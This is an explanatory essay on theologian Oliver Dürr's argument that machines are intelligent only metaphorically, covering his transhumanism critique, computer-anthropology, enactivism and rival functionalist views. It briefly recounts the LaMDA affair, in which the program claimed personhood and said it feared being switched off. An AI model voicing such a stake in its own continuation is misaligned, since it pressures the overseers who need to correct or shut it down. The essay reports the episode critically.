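# Oliver Dürr on artificial intelligence, embodiment and what makes human intelligence distinct

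## Who Oliver Dürr is and which view of the human being he opposes

Oliver Dürr is a Swiss theologian who writes and speaks about technology and the human person. Much of his recent work addresses a question that ChatGPT and similar programs have made hard to avoid, whether people still differ categorically from machines that write, translate and hold conversations. He thinks they do. In his view, human intelligence belongs to living and vulnerable bodies that share a world with others, and anyone who calls a program intelligent is speaking metaphorically. Philosophers have defended similar claims since the first decades of AI research, but Dürr takes the unusual approach of starting from the Christian teaching about what human beings can hope for. He mainly opposes a view of the human being that he believes computers have made popular.

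Oliver Dürr has directed the University of Fribourg's Center for Faith & Society since 2024, according to his staff page there, *Dr. Oliver Dürr*. He still held that post in April 2026. Since 2023 he has also been working at the University of Zurich on a habilitation, the second thesis that German-speaking universities traditionally require of future professors, within a research programme on "Digital Religion(s)". The McDonald Centre, an Oxford institute for theology and ethics, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in the same programme. His field is the theology of technology (*Techniktheologie*), which asks how technology can be part of a good life. He also has a master's degree in history, and that training shows in his case about AI, much of which is a history of ideas.

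Dürr leads the research project "Contesting Computer-Anthropologies" at Fribourg with Carmody Grey, a Catholic theologian, and Jan Segessenmann, who works on both deep learning theory and theology. The University of Fribourg's *Contesting Computer-Anthropologies* lists an advisory board that includes scientists such as Björn Ommer, who heads a machine-vision group in Munich, and Walter Senn, a computational neuroscientist in Bern. Another member is Thomas Fuchs, the Heidelberg philosopher of psychiatry whose account of the body Dürr draws on in much of his work.

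### From transhumanism to AI

Before turning to AI, Dürr wrote his doctorate on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings and overcome their biological limits through technology. In the book version, *Homo Novus* (2021), he considers whether finite beings can escape suffering, illness and death. Transhumanists answer that humanity can redeem itself through science, medicine and technology, and can take charge of its own evolution. Dürr counters with the Christian hope for a transformation that completes human beings as creatures. The subtitle includes his coinage *Vollendlichkeit*, which combines the German words for completion and finitude.

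Transhumanism has no single doctrine, and Dürr criticizes the strictly secular, materialist version. This gives him a clear opponent but narrows his critique, since a transhumanist who believes in God, or who doubts that matter is all there is, can accept much of what he says and remain a transhumanist.

Dürr (2021) states his objection most briefly in the abstract of *They shout, "Peace! Peace!", But There Is no Peace*, an article from the pandemic. He accuses transhumanists of reducing the world to information and therefore imagining that people could control it completely. By blurring the line between the digital and the human, he argues, they underestimate human beings and overestimate what technology will be able to do. He regards the search for technical immortality as a modern form of the sin of overreach.

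Two years later Dürr (2023), in *Transhumanismus*, presented this research to a wider public and added a historical criticism. One of the book's two main theses is that today's transhumanists cannot successfully separate themselves from the dark past of plans to improve humanity, which for Dürr includes National Socialism and communism. He acknowledges that most of them would object, and he discusses their objections. He treats their programme as an attempt at a "liberal" eugenics. How far this criticism applies depends on what made the older programmes evil. Transhumanists who reject coercion can answer it if the evil was state coercion, but not if it was the very idea of treating human beings as material for improvement. The other main thesis is that a Christian theology of technology can take over what is good in transhumanism, such as the wish to relieve suffering, without its view of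 the human being. Dürr does not oppose technology itself, and one of his headings reads, in translation, "Progress? Yes, please! Transhumanism? No, thank you!"

The chapter most relevant to AI is on "mind-uploading", the idea of transferring a person's mind to a computer. This idea presupposes that consciousness is a pattern of brain activity that could also run on other hardware. Anyone who accepts this has little reason in principle to deny that a machine could have a mind that was not copied from a human. Dürr opens the book with a dispute over such a machine. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published an interview with LaMDA, a language program whose replies included statements that it was a person and feared being switched off. Lemoine believed the replies and called for LaMDA's rights to be defended; Google put him on leave and later dismissed him. Dürr uses the affair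 to ask what consciousness, personal identity and intelligence are, questions that are central to his later work on AI.

Pachta-Reyhofen (2023), in *Oliver Dürrs christliche Kritik am Transhumanismus*, discussed both books for the Catholic theological journal *Communio*. The article's online headline sums up Dürr's position that human life reaches completion within its finitude, not by escaping it. The University of Fribourg's *Are you transhuman?* (2023) announced a public debate on 30 November 2023 between Dürr and Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher in Rome who defends transhumanism, with the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger as host. The announcement describes only the speakers and the theme, the place of human beings in a world with AI and robots.

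### His texts and talks on AI

Dürr mostly writes about AI itself with others, and the claims in those texts belong to all their authors. The most technical of these texts is a review in the journal *AI and Ethics* by Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues (2023). *Assessing deep learning* explains the technology to humanities scholars and then proposes a research programme for them. Thilo Stadelmann heads an AI centre at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, and the other two authors are Dürr and the theologian Andrew Davison.

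In October 2023, Dürr, Segessenmann and Steinmann published a second article, *Meaning, Form and the Limits of Natural Language Processing*, for philosophers and theologians. According to its abstract, the article contrasts a theory that treats language as information with a holistic theory that draws on enactivism, the view that cognition arises in a living organism's active dealings with its environment. In September 2024, the journal *Philosophy, Theology and the Sciences* published a special issue, *Contesting Computer Anthropologies*, which Dürr edited with Davison and Grey. He also wrote an article for the issue with Fuchs and Oskar Aszmann.

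Dürr's most accessible statement as sole author is *Here's why AI needs a theology of tech*, an undated essay for general readers from the period when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. In it, he argues that algorithms are at best an extension of human intelligence.

He has also discussed AI with churches, speaking on 16 April 2026 to the ethics advisory board of the Community of Protestant Churches in Europe (CPCE). According to the CPCE's *AI, Responsibility, and the Church’s Role in Protecting Human Relationships* (2026), he described practical uses as well as dangers, including false information that inexperienced users fail to spot and companies that earn money from relationship bots. On this account, statistical models that analyse masses of data and produce plausible responses lie behind both the industry's promises and the public's fears. He and his co-authors had given essentially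 the same description in 2023, although the systems had changed a great deal by 2026.

### What a language model is

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Dürr describes the technology from the bottom up, as layers of simple computational units that together encode one very complicated mathematical function. Segessenmann and colleagues illustrate the principle with a smaller program that reads handwritten digits. An image of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as 784 numbers, one for the shade of each pixel. Every unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a kind of threshold. The following layer does the same with the new numbers. The final layer produces ten values, the probabilities that the image shows each digit from 0 to 9.

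The weights start out random. During training, an error score measures how far each output is from the correct answer, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the score. After many examples the network recognizes digits well, though nobody has programmed in a description of what a 7 looks like.

A language model applies the same method to text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each of them by a list of numbers. Its task follows from a basic rule of probability. If the vertical bar stands for "given", the probability of a short sentence is

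P(He sits on a bench) = P(He) × P(sits | He) × P(on | He sits) × P(a | He sits on) × P(bench | He sits on a)

so a program that can estimate each factor can also continue a text. A mechanism called self-attention calculates how much each earlier word should count for the next one, however far back it stands. Take a sentence about a book that does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big. Grammar alone leaves open whether "it" is the book or the suitcase, and self-attention lets the model connect the word with the book. The program then draws the next token at random from the likelier candidates, in proportion to their probabilities, appends it and begins again. This is why one question can produce different answers on different days. The co-authors remark that the "creativity" of a chatbot corresponds to this random draw and has little to do with what people mean by the word.

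"No magic is involved here," Dürr writes in the essay; "it is simply applied mathematics." That is true of every step, but Segessenmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot fully explain the result. Researchers can follow the arithmetic at the lowest level and see what the program achieves at the highest, but they lack a meaningful account of what happens in between. They also cannot fully explain why very large networks handle new cases so well, when older theory predicted that such networks would fit their training examples too closely and fail elsewhere. Dürr's description therefore rules out a secret ingredient but does not settle which abilities the arithmetic produces, which is what he and his critics disagree about.

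Developers also give the models of 2026 a good deal of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs, such as working code or a correct proof, more likely. They also run the models as agents that use software, process the results and choose the next step, on tasks that can last hours or days.

### The human being in the image of the machine

Dürr and his co-authors worry less about these programs than about what people conclude from them about themselves. In *Contesting Computer-Anthropologies*, the summary of their project, Grey, Dürr and Segessenmann call this conclusion computer-anthropology. It is the view that "human beings are basically information processors", calculating machines whose reason is a form of computation. Those who hold it use the computer's intelligence as the norm for measuring human intelligence.

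A second habit, describing machines in human terms, reinforces the first by making machines seem more like people. Engineers have long said that a control device "seeks" its target value, which did no harm because nobody thought the device wanted anything. With AI, such language has become ambiguous. When a journalist or researcher reports that a model reads, understands or is curious, some readers take this as shorthand and others take it literally, as Lemoine did.

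People compared themselves with machines long before the computer. Segessenmann and colleagues trace the comparison to antiquity and say it became widely plausible in the seventeenth century, when scholars began to explain the whole of nature as a mechanism. From then on, people modelled the human body on the most advanced machines of their time. In Descartes' time these were organ pipes and the moving figures in the royal gardens of France, and later they were cameras, radio and the electrical systems of the early twentieth century. With the computer, the latest of these models, people began to describe the mind as software and the body as the hardware, or "wetware", on which it runs.

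In *Transhumanismus*, Dürr divides this history into two steps, from the human being as a machine to the human being as a machine that processes information. The second step needed theories as well as metaphors. Behaviourists put aside the question of what intelligence is and ascribed it to whatever behaves intelligently. Alan Turing's 1950 test applies this idea. A tester chats with a person and with a program, and the program passes if the tester cannot reliably tell which is which. But an engineer who wants to build an intelligent machine has to know how intelligence works, and functionalism offered an account of that. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. In the version that the co-authors describe, the mind holds inner representations of outer things and manipulates them by formal rules, much as a computer manipulates symbols.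 On that view, silicon might work as well as nerve cells.

The pioneers of neural networks took their basic idea from learning in living brains, but the co-authors argue that people are now judged by definitions of intelligence that engineers made for machines.

The history gives grounds for suspicion, since each age seems to have wrongly likened human beings to its best machine. But it cannot show that the computer model is false, because a good comparison may follow a series of poor ones. A defender of the model can also reply that computation, unlike an organ or a camera, is a general theory of what any rule-governed process can do. The case against the model therefore needs other arguments, and the co-authors offer several, including that the model leaves out lived experience.

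Their label also covers people who disagree with one another. A functionalist may hold that minds are computational and still deny that any present language model has one, and the co-authors concede that many people who talk of "wetware" intend no philosophical claim. How many people think of themselves as computers is an empirical question, and Grey and colleagues present their diagnosis as a hypothesis. A partner team at the Vienna University of Economics and Business has begun to measure something close to it. According to WU Vienna's *Contesting Computer-Anthropologies*, between April 2022 and January 2025 the team developed an instrument that detects posthumanist beliefs in a population, and it plans to repeat the measurement in a worldwide comparison.

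## Why Dürr calls machines intelligent only in a metaphorical sense

In an essay on a theology of technology for the online magazine *Seen & Unseen*, Dürr claims that machines are intelligent only metaphorically. The University of Fribourg dates the essay to 21 March 2024. He says that whether algorithms are intelligent depends on what the word means, and he lists four possible meanings: the ability to do simple calculations, the ability to process data, the more abstract ability to solve problems, and insight, which he calls by the Latin word *intellectus*. Medieval philosophers distinguished *intellectus*, the grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning from one truth to another. A student who follows every line of a proof without seeing why the theorem holds has reasoned correctly but lacks insight.

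Dürr accepts that machines calculate and process data, but he attributes insight only to embodied human reason. "Computers do not have problems," he writes, "only unproblematic states they are in." When a route planner finds the quickest way to a hospital, the problem is the driver's. The program only passes from one state to the next and would be no worse off if it stopped halfway. On this view, people use algorithms to solve problems, and an algorithm looks intelligent only in relation to someone's purpose.

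Dürr argues that being intelligent in the strict sense requires understanding, so that the results of one's thinking mean something to oneself. Programs generate their results from statistical probabilities and understand none of them, so he calls them intelligent only metaphorically. His claim that strict intelligence requires understanding needs more defence than he gives it. If "intelligent" really has four senses, a program that solves problems is literally intelligent in one of them, just as a pocket calculator literally calculates. Calling it intelligent is a metaphor only if insight is the word's core meaning and the other senses derive from it. Dürr complains that scientists gave up the richer notion because they wanted an objective account, but that origin does not make their usage improper. He is also more cautious about the future than his conclusion suggests, since he says only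 that nobody can foresee the difference disappearing with current kinds of AI.

### Where the name came from

Dürr partly blames the confusion on John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field. According to Dürr, McCarthy preferred "artificial intelligence" to more fitting descriptions such as "complex information processing" mainly because it sounded more likely to attract funding.

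The name did first appear in a grant application. *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, follows the Oxford English Dictionary in tracing the name to a 13-page application from the summer of 1955. In it, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people study the subject for two months at Dartmouth College. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (1994), they sent the proposal to the Rockefeller Foundation and received $7,500.

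McCarthy mostly gave reasons other than funding for the term "artificial intelligence". In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) wrote that one reason was to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. He thought its emphasis was misguided and wanted neither to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru nor to argue with him. In Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled that he and Shannon had earlier collected papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, hoping for work on artificial intelligence, but many contributors wrote about automata. For the summer project, he "had to call it something". In a televised debate with the mathematician James Lighthill in the early 1970s, he did say that he had invented the term while trying to fund the summer study, but he went on to tell the story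 of the misleading *Automata Studies* title there too. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used the label "complex information processing" for their own work.

McCarthy coined the name while seeking funding, but there is little evidence that money was his main motive. Dürr could still be right, because McCarthy was recalling events from decades earlier, and few researchers volunteer that they chose a title to attract funding. His motive matters little, though, because a name chosen to please a foundation may still be accurate.

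McCarthy meant the name literally, which should trouble Dürr more. When the interviewer in 2007 spoke of computers imitating intelligence, McCarthy objected to the word "imitate". He tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human being, a Martian or a mechanism did them. Dürr has to argue against this rival definition.

### Behaviour and function

Both behaviourists and functionalists could accept McCarthy's definition. For a behaviourist, anything that behaves intelligently is intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated an awkward consequence of this view by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. The machine would pass Turing's test by looking up its replies, and a behaviourist would have no grounds for denying that it is intelligent.

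Functionalists do have such a ground, because they care about the organization behind the behaviour. They define pain, for instance, as the state that injury causes and that in turn makes a creature wince, seek relief and avoid the cause next time. An octopus has a nervous system very unlike a human one but can still be in pain if something in it plays this role. Functionalists define believing, remembering and inferring by their roles too. On this view, Block's machine does not believe or infer anything, because nothing inside it plays those roles, but a machine with the right inner organization would.

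Dürr says that the newer approaches deliberately leave out what intelligence is and describe only how it operates. That is fair to behaviourists, but a functionalist would answer that a full description of how a mental state operates already says what it is, just as explaining what a valve does says what a valve is. Dürr and his co-authors therefore need arguments against equating what a mental state is with how it operates. Segessenmann and colleagues offer three arguments against the computer-anthropology built on that equation, the view that human beings are in essence information processors.

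### The little man in the brain

Neuroscientists often write that the brain perceives, decides or remembers. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny called this the homunculus fallacy, after the Latin for "little man", because it treats the brain as a small person inside the large one. Perceiving and deciding are things that whole people and animals do, and ascribing them to the brain doesn't explain them. If I see a tree because my brain looks at an inner picture of it, someone still has to explain how my brain looks at pictures, and adding a second observer inside the brain would raise the same question.

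Kenny supports the charge by distinguishing states from capacities. An engineer can describe the state of a chip completely by listing its voltages. Describing a capacity, like knowing French, requires saying what would count as using it, such as ordering a meal, following a film or noticing a wrong ending. A timetable contains the departure time of every train but doesn't know any of them. Segessenmann and colleagues argue that a brain or a deep learning system may likewise contain information, but only persons and, to some degree, animals can know it.

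They name Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher who did much to popularize functionalism, among the critics who equate knowing something with being in a neural state. Dennett's actual reply was subtler. He agreed that persons, rather than parts of their brains, know and feel in the full sense, and in 1969 he had distinguished explanations of persons from explanations of their parts. But he thought researchers may use "know" and "feel" in a weaker sense for parts of the brain, because the parts do simpler versions of what the person does. The regress then ends because each team of little men is more stupid than the one it explains, until those at the bottom only switch on and off and a mechanism can replace them.

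The network that reads handwritten digits is a small example of this, since it sorts the images correctly even though none of its units recognizes a 7. Using words like "recognize" in a weaker sense is harmless here and leads to a real explanation, at least for abilities that can be defined by their results. The example leaves open whether this also works for feeling.

The charge has a further gap when applied to AI. Kenny's fallacy is attributing to a part what belongs to the whole, and an AI agent is not a part of a person. To rule out that such a system could be a whole with capacities of its own, the co-authors would have to show that capacities of this kind need a living being. Their distinction between states and capacities even gives a little support to the view that machines can be literally intelligent. If knowing is an ability, and an ability is defined by what counts as exercising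 it, then a system that reliably does what a knowledgeable person does has some claim to know, a point much like one McCarthy made.

### The physiologist who can already see

The next argument comes from the German philosopher Peter Janich, who compared an anatomist with a physiologist. The anatomist studies the human skeleton from outside, and her findings would hold even if she had no skeleton herself. The physiologist studies sight and has to take part in it himself. He knew what seeing is long before he entered a laboratory, and without that everyday knowledge he would have nothing to explain, because no measurement of the optic nerve identifies its signals as seeing.

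Segessenmann and colleagues conclude that if Janich is right, a purely formal account of cognition must fail. Formal language cannot express a participant's perspective, so such an account has to start from experience and can never derive it. They make the same objection to theories that explain consciousness through higher-level systems monitoring lower-level ones, because the monitoring would already have to be conscious.

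A functionalist can reply that a subject can be explained even if experience is needed to identify it. People first identified heat by feeling warm, and physicists later explained it as the motion of molecules. Zoologists study how bats find their way by echoes without having a bat's experience. Using a thing to explain it is not viciously circular either, since linguists explain grammar in grammatical sentences.

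Janich's defenders have a good answer to the example of heat. Physicists could set the feeling of warmth aside because heat was never the same thing as the feeling, but someone who sets the feeling aside when explaining experience is no longer explaining experience. The crux is that functionalists think a complete account of the roles leaves nothing out, while Dürr thinks it leaves out what it is like to be a conscious person who desires some things and abhors others.

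Yet even if he is right, the argument shows little about machines. A formal description of a human brain also leaves out seeing, but people still see. A description can omit something that the thing it describes has, so the argument counts against a theory of the mind but cannot by itself show that a machine lacks a mind.

### Dignity and the image of God

Segessenmann and colleagues call their last concern, the harm that can come from thinking of people as computers, the gravest. They write that people who regarded others as programmable machines have a sinister record, and that the computer model encourages a modern fatalism. Liberal democracies rest on dignity, liberty and autonomy, which presuppose that each person is more than a disposable thing. If people are nothing but computational processes, other computational processes can replace them. They therefore advise even those who lean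 towards the computer model not to assume it until the evidence is overwhelming.

Bad consequences do not make a view false. The advice about prudence is partly consistent with this, since it concerns what to assume and leaves open what is true. It has some force as advice, because a society does great harm if it wrongly treats people as machines and seems to lose little if it wrongly treats them as more than machines. But this comparison leaves out possible harm to machines, because if a machine did have a mind, a high standard of proof would delay its recognition.

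The consequences also probably do not follow. A functionalist can base human dignity on the capacities to suffer, to love particular people and to plan a life, which are no less real if computation underlies them. Belief in something beyond mechanism does not reliably protect people either, since many slaveholders believed in immortal souls.

Dürr gives dignity another foundation, describing human beings in the essay as "embodied, rational, free, and endowed with incomparable dignity as images of God". The phrase "images of God" goes back to the first chapter of Genesis, which does not explain it. For centuries theologians located the image in the intellect, which set people apart from animals. After Darwin, many theologians located it instead in the relationship between God and human beings or in the task that God gives them.

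The choice between these readings determines how much AI matters to his case. If the image of God lies in reason, machines that reason better are a problem for that reading, and so is the dignity of infants and people with severe dementia, which Christians do not doubt. If God confers the image through a relationship, machines cannot threaten it, but whether they are intelligent is then irrelevant to human dignity. Dürr's list includes both rationality and the image without saying how they are connected. The 2023 article leans towards the safer position, describing a humanism that is open to religion without requiring it and that does not set human worth in competition with beings that share our rationality.

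Other Catholic and Protestant thinkers face the same choice. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Transhumanismus*, an essay in the German Catholic journal Herder Korrespondenz, opens by arguing that the decisive question is not which last exclusive ability people can still reserve for themselves. In Austria, Kathpress' *Experten* (2026) reported a similar warning from the Salzburg priest and AI specialist Johannes Lackner and a member of a religious order against reducing human beings to their performance. Dürr can accept this advice only in part. He does not rest his case on any task that machines will never perform, but he does reserve insight for humans, which looks very much like a last exclusive ability.

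### Machines that prove theorems

McCarthy challenged philosophers who doubted AI to name the easiest task they thought computers could not do. In his 1989 review, he complained that one such critic, who called artificial intelligence a category error, never made clear whether programs must perform worse than people at anything. Dürr would have to give a similar answer, and the mathematics of 2026 shows what he would lose and what he would protect by doing so.

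In October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month. The conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which hardly any can. It follows that, for many practical problems, nobody will find an efficient method even slightly better than the standard approximations unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely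 new construction.

If intelligence means problem-solving, this settles the matter. Dürr can still say that the problem belonged to the mathematicians, who wanted an answer, and that the program wanted nothing, but that doesn't make "solved" a metaphor. People ordinarily use the word literally for a student who works through an assigned exercise without caring about it.

Two of his supporting claims hold up less well. Dürr wrote that programs operate at most with the human intelligence contained in their training data. The model surely owed its concepts to human mathematicians, as every mathematician does, but the new construction was not in that data. In the 2023 article, Segessenmann and colleagues contrasted human learning with function approximation that "does not generalize well". That remark is now out of date, and it was already hard to reconcile with their description elsewhere in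 the article of how surprisingly well large networks handle new examples. One network they describe had 480 million adjustable weights and only 1.2 million training images, yet it could still handle images outside its training set. They are still right that no theory rules out a wild error on some unfamiliar input.

Sceptics outside theology had described similar limits. At the end of September 2026, the introduction to hpd's interview with the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg, *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“*, said that AI systems soon reach their limits in understanding, abstraction and setting their own goals. The proof about a week later made the claim about abstraction look hard to defend, but it had no bearing on the claim about goals, because people had chosen the problem.

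Whether the model had insight is harder to say, partly because Dürr's notion of insight combines seeing why a theorem holds with finding the result meaningful. A new construction would persuade most people that a human mathematician had seen why the theorem holds, though Lean can confirm only that every step follows, which is *ratio* and not *intellectus*. No proof can show that the result meant something to its author, because it would read the same either way. In 2023 the co-authors still called it a matter of interpretation whether a language model's command of text amounts to understanding. To support his flat denial a year later, Dürr has to explain why nothing can matter to a machine, and he looks for the explanation in the living body.

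## Why Dürr thinks understanding needs a living body

In his essay, Dürr only briefly discusses the research that he thinks explains why nothing can matter to a machine. Theories of embodied cognition, which examine how the body and its surroundings contribute to thinking, seem to him more promising than comparing the mind to software. People experience, think and live with others as living organisms, whereas "AI has no need for such a living body", a difference he calls categorical. He explains why in texts he wrote with others, drawing mostly on Thomas Fuchs.

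### How an organism comes to have a world

Dürr and his co-authors favour enactivism, which starts from the fact that living things must keep producing themselves. A cell takes in nutrients and uses them to rebuild its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and it dies when it can no longer do so. Enactivists call such a system autopoietic, from the Greek for "self" and "production". In *Understanding Sophia?*, Fuchs (2022) contrasts organisms with robots, which people assemble from finished parts and which can break down but not die.

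Because an organism can fail to maintain itself, some things around it are good for it and others are bad. Fuchs (2023) points out in *Verkörperung und Beziehung* that even a bacterium distinguishes good food from bad and moves accordingly. Higher animals also feel the state of their bodies. When they run short of energy or water, they feel hunger or thirst and look for food or drink. Drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, Fuchs thinks that consciousness begins with this regulation of the whole body and that a brain alone could not produce it.

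An organism's perception and action also shape each other. Someone feeling for keys at the bottom of a bag moves her fingers according to what she has just touched, and each movement determines what she touches next. Enactivists think that all perception works more like this than like taking a photograph. An animal's needs and movements therefore help determine what its world contains. Hoff and Dürr (2025), in *Umrisse einer trinitarischen Technikanthropologie*, give the example of a toad and a beetle that inhabit the same pond but live in different worlds. Similarly, a forester, a hiker and a soldier on reconnaissance look at the same trees but notice and value different things.

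German distinguishes the *Körper*, the physical object that a doctor can weigh, from the *Leib*, or lived body, which a person experiences from within and acts through. A person reaching for a cup pays attention to the cup and hardly notices her arm unless it is tired or injured. Tools can become part of the lived body, as when a blind person feels the pavement at the tip of the cane. Dürr and the Innsbruck theologian Hoff take this account from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, and especially from Max Scheler, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. They connect it with the cognitive science of Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, and treat Fuchs's books as the fundamental works on the subject.

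Only part of the field of embodied cognition supports Dürr, however. Many researchers think a body matters because it moves and senses, which a robot can also do, whereas Dürr needs the stronger claim that the body must be alive. Hoff and Dürr acknowledge that some interpret embodiment in line with computer-anthropology.

### From needs to meaning

With that claim in place, the argument about language models has three premises:

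1. To understand a word, it must mean something to someone.
2. Things mean something only to a being with needs of its own.
3. A language model has no living body and no such needs.

It follows that a model understands nothing, and its output has meaning only for people. This is why Dürr says that computers have no problems, "only unproblematic states they are in". Segessenmann and colleagues add that a problem, in the full sense, is something a living being wants to solve because its self-preservation is at stake.

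They also borrow a comparison from Fuchs and the British philosopher Raymond Tallis, that a timetable contains departure times without knowing them. The 8.15 bus matters to the woman at the stop because she will be late for work if she misses it. The comparison illustrates caring well, but it understates what a language model can do. Unlike a timetable, a language model can suggest another route when the 8.15 doesn't come, or explain why the woman might be annoyed.

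The word "someone" in the first premise comes from the German philosopher Robert Spaemann, who described a person as someone in contrast to something. Segessenmann and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a description of its present state can explain a thing but not a person. They admit that this does not settle what makes a being a person. If "someone" already means a living person, the first premise excludes machines by definition, and the argument assumes its conclusion. To avoid this, the argument has to use the word more loosely, for any subject to whom something can matter, and rely on the premise about needs to exclude machines.

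### Meeting others

Alan Turing responded to the objection that a machine's words have no thinking subject behind them. He argued that nobody can directly observe another person's thinking either, so critics who deny that a machine that converses well can think should, to be consistent, also doubt that other people think.

Fuchs replies that people do not infer from behaviour that others have minds. A father who hears his baby cry responds to a being whose life he shares, without reasoning from the noise to a probable inner state. People are born, grow, sleep and die, and they need air, food and warmth. They interpret what anyone says against this common background. Fuchs calls this shared form of life "conviviality". A computer has no part in it, so he thinks that humanlike performance gives no reason to presume it has a mind.

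This describes everyday life convincingly, but people respond in the same immediate way to things without minds. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and most viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions and feelings. Fuchs himself notes that a robotic lawnmower searching for its charging station can arouse sympathy, which he calls an illusion because the lawnmower has no experience. To tell when the response is an illusion, he needs to know which beings can have experiences, and he cannot learn that from the immediacy of the response. Conviviality therefore depends on the claim that only living beings have experiences, so it cannot serve as evidence for that claim.

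### Three ways to say "I am hungry"

Suppose a woman who has missed lunch tells a friend that she is hungry. Her body lacks energy, she feels it, and the smell from a bakery attracts her more than it did at breakfast. She wants him to do something about it, perhaps to stop and eat. He understands her partly because he has been hungry himself.

A chatbot can write the same sentence while playing a character. It can also explain what causes hunger and recommend a restaurant, but nothing in the computer needs food. Fuchs gives a similar explanation for why LaMDA, the Google program, wrote that it feared being switched off. Machines with that fear are a cliché of science fiction, and LaMDA had access to such stories, which made the reply probable. In his view, only a being that can die can be afraid. The sentence can still affect its reader. *Artificial companions shape embodied desire and human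 attraction* argues that artificial companions may feel no attachment but can still make a user feel understood.

A robot that announces hunger when its battery falls to five per cent is a harder case. Its sentence tracks a real shortage, and the same internal state sends it to the charging station. A functionalist could regard that state as a very simple relative of hunger. Fuchs would say that the robot has no concern for its own preservation. A robot with an empty battery can stand in a cupboard for a month and then carry on, whereas starvation destroys the body an animal would need to recover. This difference is real, but it is less obvious that things can matter to a being only if a lack can threaten its existence.

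### Two theories of language and LeCun's machine

In their 2023 article, Dürr and colleagues apply these ideas to language. They assess two kinds of system, including the type of model behind ChatGPT, using both the theory that treats language as information and the enactivist theory. From the enactivist standpoint, they find "currently no reason" to assume that models of the ChatGPT type have a capacity for language comparable to humans'.

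The other system was still largely a plan. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a machine that would learn from interacting with the world as well as from language. It would build a "world model" to predict the results of its possible actions, then choose the action whose predicted outcome scored best. LeCun included a fixed component to measure the machine's discomfort, which he likened to pain and hunger.

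Dürr and his co-authors do not regard this plan as a significant step towards human language, although it seems to answer the complaint that language models have only words. They argue that it still lacks essential features that the human capacity for language depends on. Fuchs distinguishes "mechanistic" embodiment, which sensors and motors provide, from "vital" embodiment, which only a metabolism provides. This suggests that an enactivist would object to the machine's lack of a metabolism. On this view, LeCun's discomfort component is a number that engineers have programmed the machine to keep low.

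Jan Segessenmann, who co-wrote that article, has since become more hopeful about world models. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, say that language models lack an embodied and causal understanding of the words they use, and describe world models as a possible way forward because developers train them to predict the consequences of actions. That makes part of the deficit an engineering problem. A machine might learn what happens when a glass falls off a table without caring whether it breaks. *Ensourced Speech*, an essay that takes up LeCun's criticism of language models, reports that he left Meta in January 2026 to found AMI Labs, which raised one billion dollars in March to develop an alternative. The company's success would show that machines can acquire more common sense by learning cause and effect, but Fuchs could accept that and still deny that they understand anything.

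### Can words get their meaning from other words?

Critics of the first premise deny that meaning must always be meaning to someone. In 2022, the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because a concept's meaning depends largely on its relations to other concepts. Knowing what "aunt" means, for example, is mostly knowing how aunts are related to parents, sisters and nieces. A model whose internal states reproduce these relations would have part of the meaning, even without any experience of aunts. Even people blind from birth can learn such relations from others, for instance that blood is red and that orange is closer to red than to blue.

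Many researchers object that words defined only by other words are not connected to things in the world, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Some philosophers reply that this "symbol grounding problem" does not arise for language models. In their view, the words of a natural language get their meaning from the rules by which a community uses them, so no speaker has to privately link each word to a thing. A model trained on the community's texts therefore uses words that already have a meaning.

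*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* addresses part of the dispute mathematically. It examines whether a system that sees only text, but can use assertions in that text as indirect clues, can recover relations of meaning, such as which expressions are equivalent. Such a system can do this for languages in which every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs. When the value changes with the context, as it does for "here" or "she", the task can be impossible for any program. This limit applies to perfect recovery, so a model may still do very well. It also concerns access to the world, which a camera might partly provide, and has nothing to do with being alive.

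Segessenmann and colleagues grant much of this. They write that the performance of language models seems to show how much the texts people write reflect contact with the real world. But they can distinguish what a word means in a language from what it means to a particular being. "Fire" has the same dictionary meaning in a chemistry lesson and in a crowded theatre, but in the theatre it makes people run.

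Fuchs similarly distinguishes understanding a text from understanding another person, which involves grasping what that person intends and feels, and he discusses only the second. He says that when a friend asks for a hammer, understanding consists in a feeling of familiarity with the words and the situation, and handing over the hammer is merely a consequence. This gives the feeling too much weight, because someone can feel sure of having understood and still fetch a saw, and a carpenter can understand the request and pass the hammer without any noticeable feeling. The premise is therefore plausible if understanding a word means caring about what it refers to, but much weaker if it means knowing how to use the word correctly.

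### Must the need be biological?

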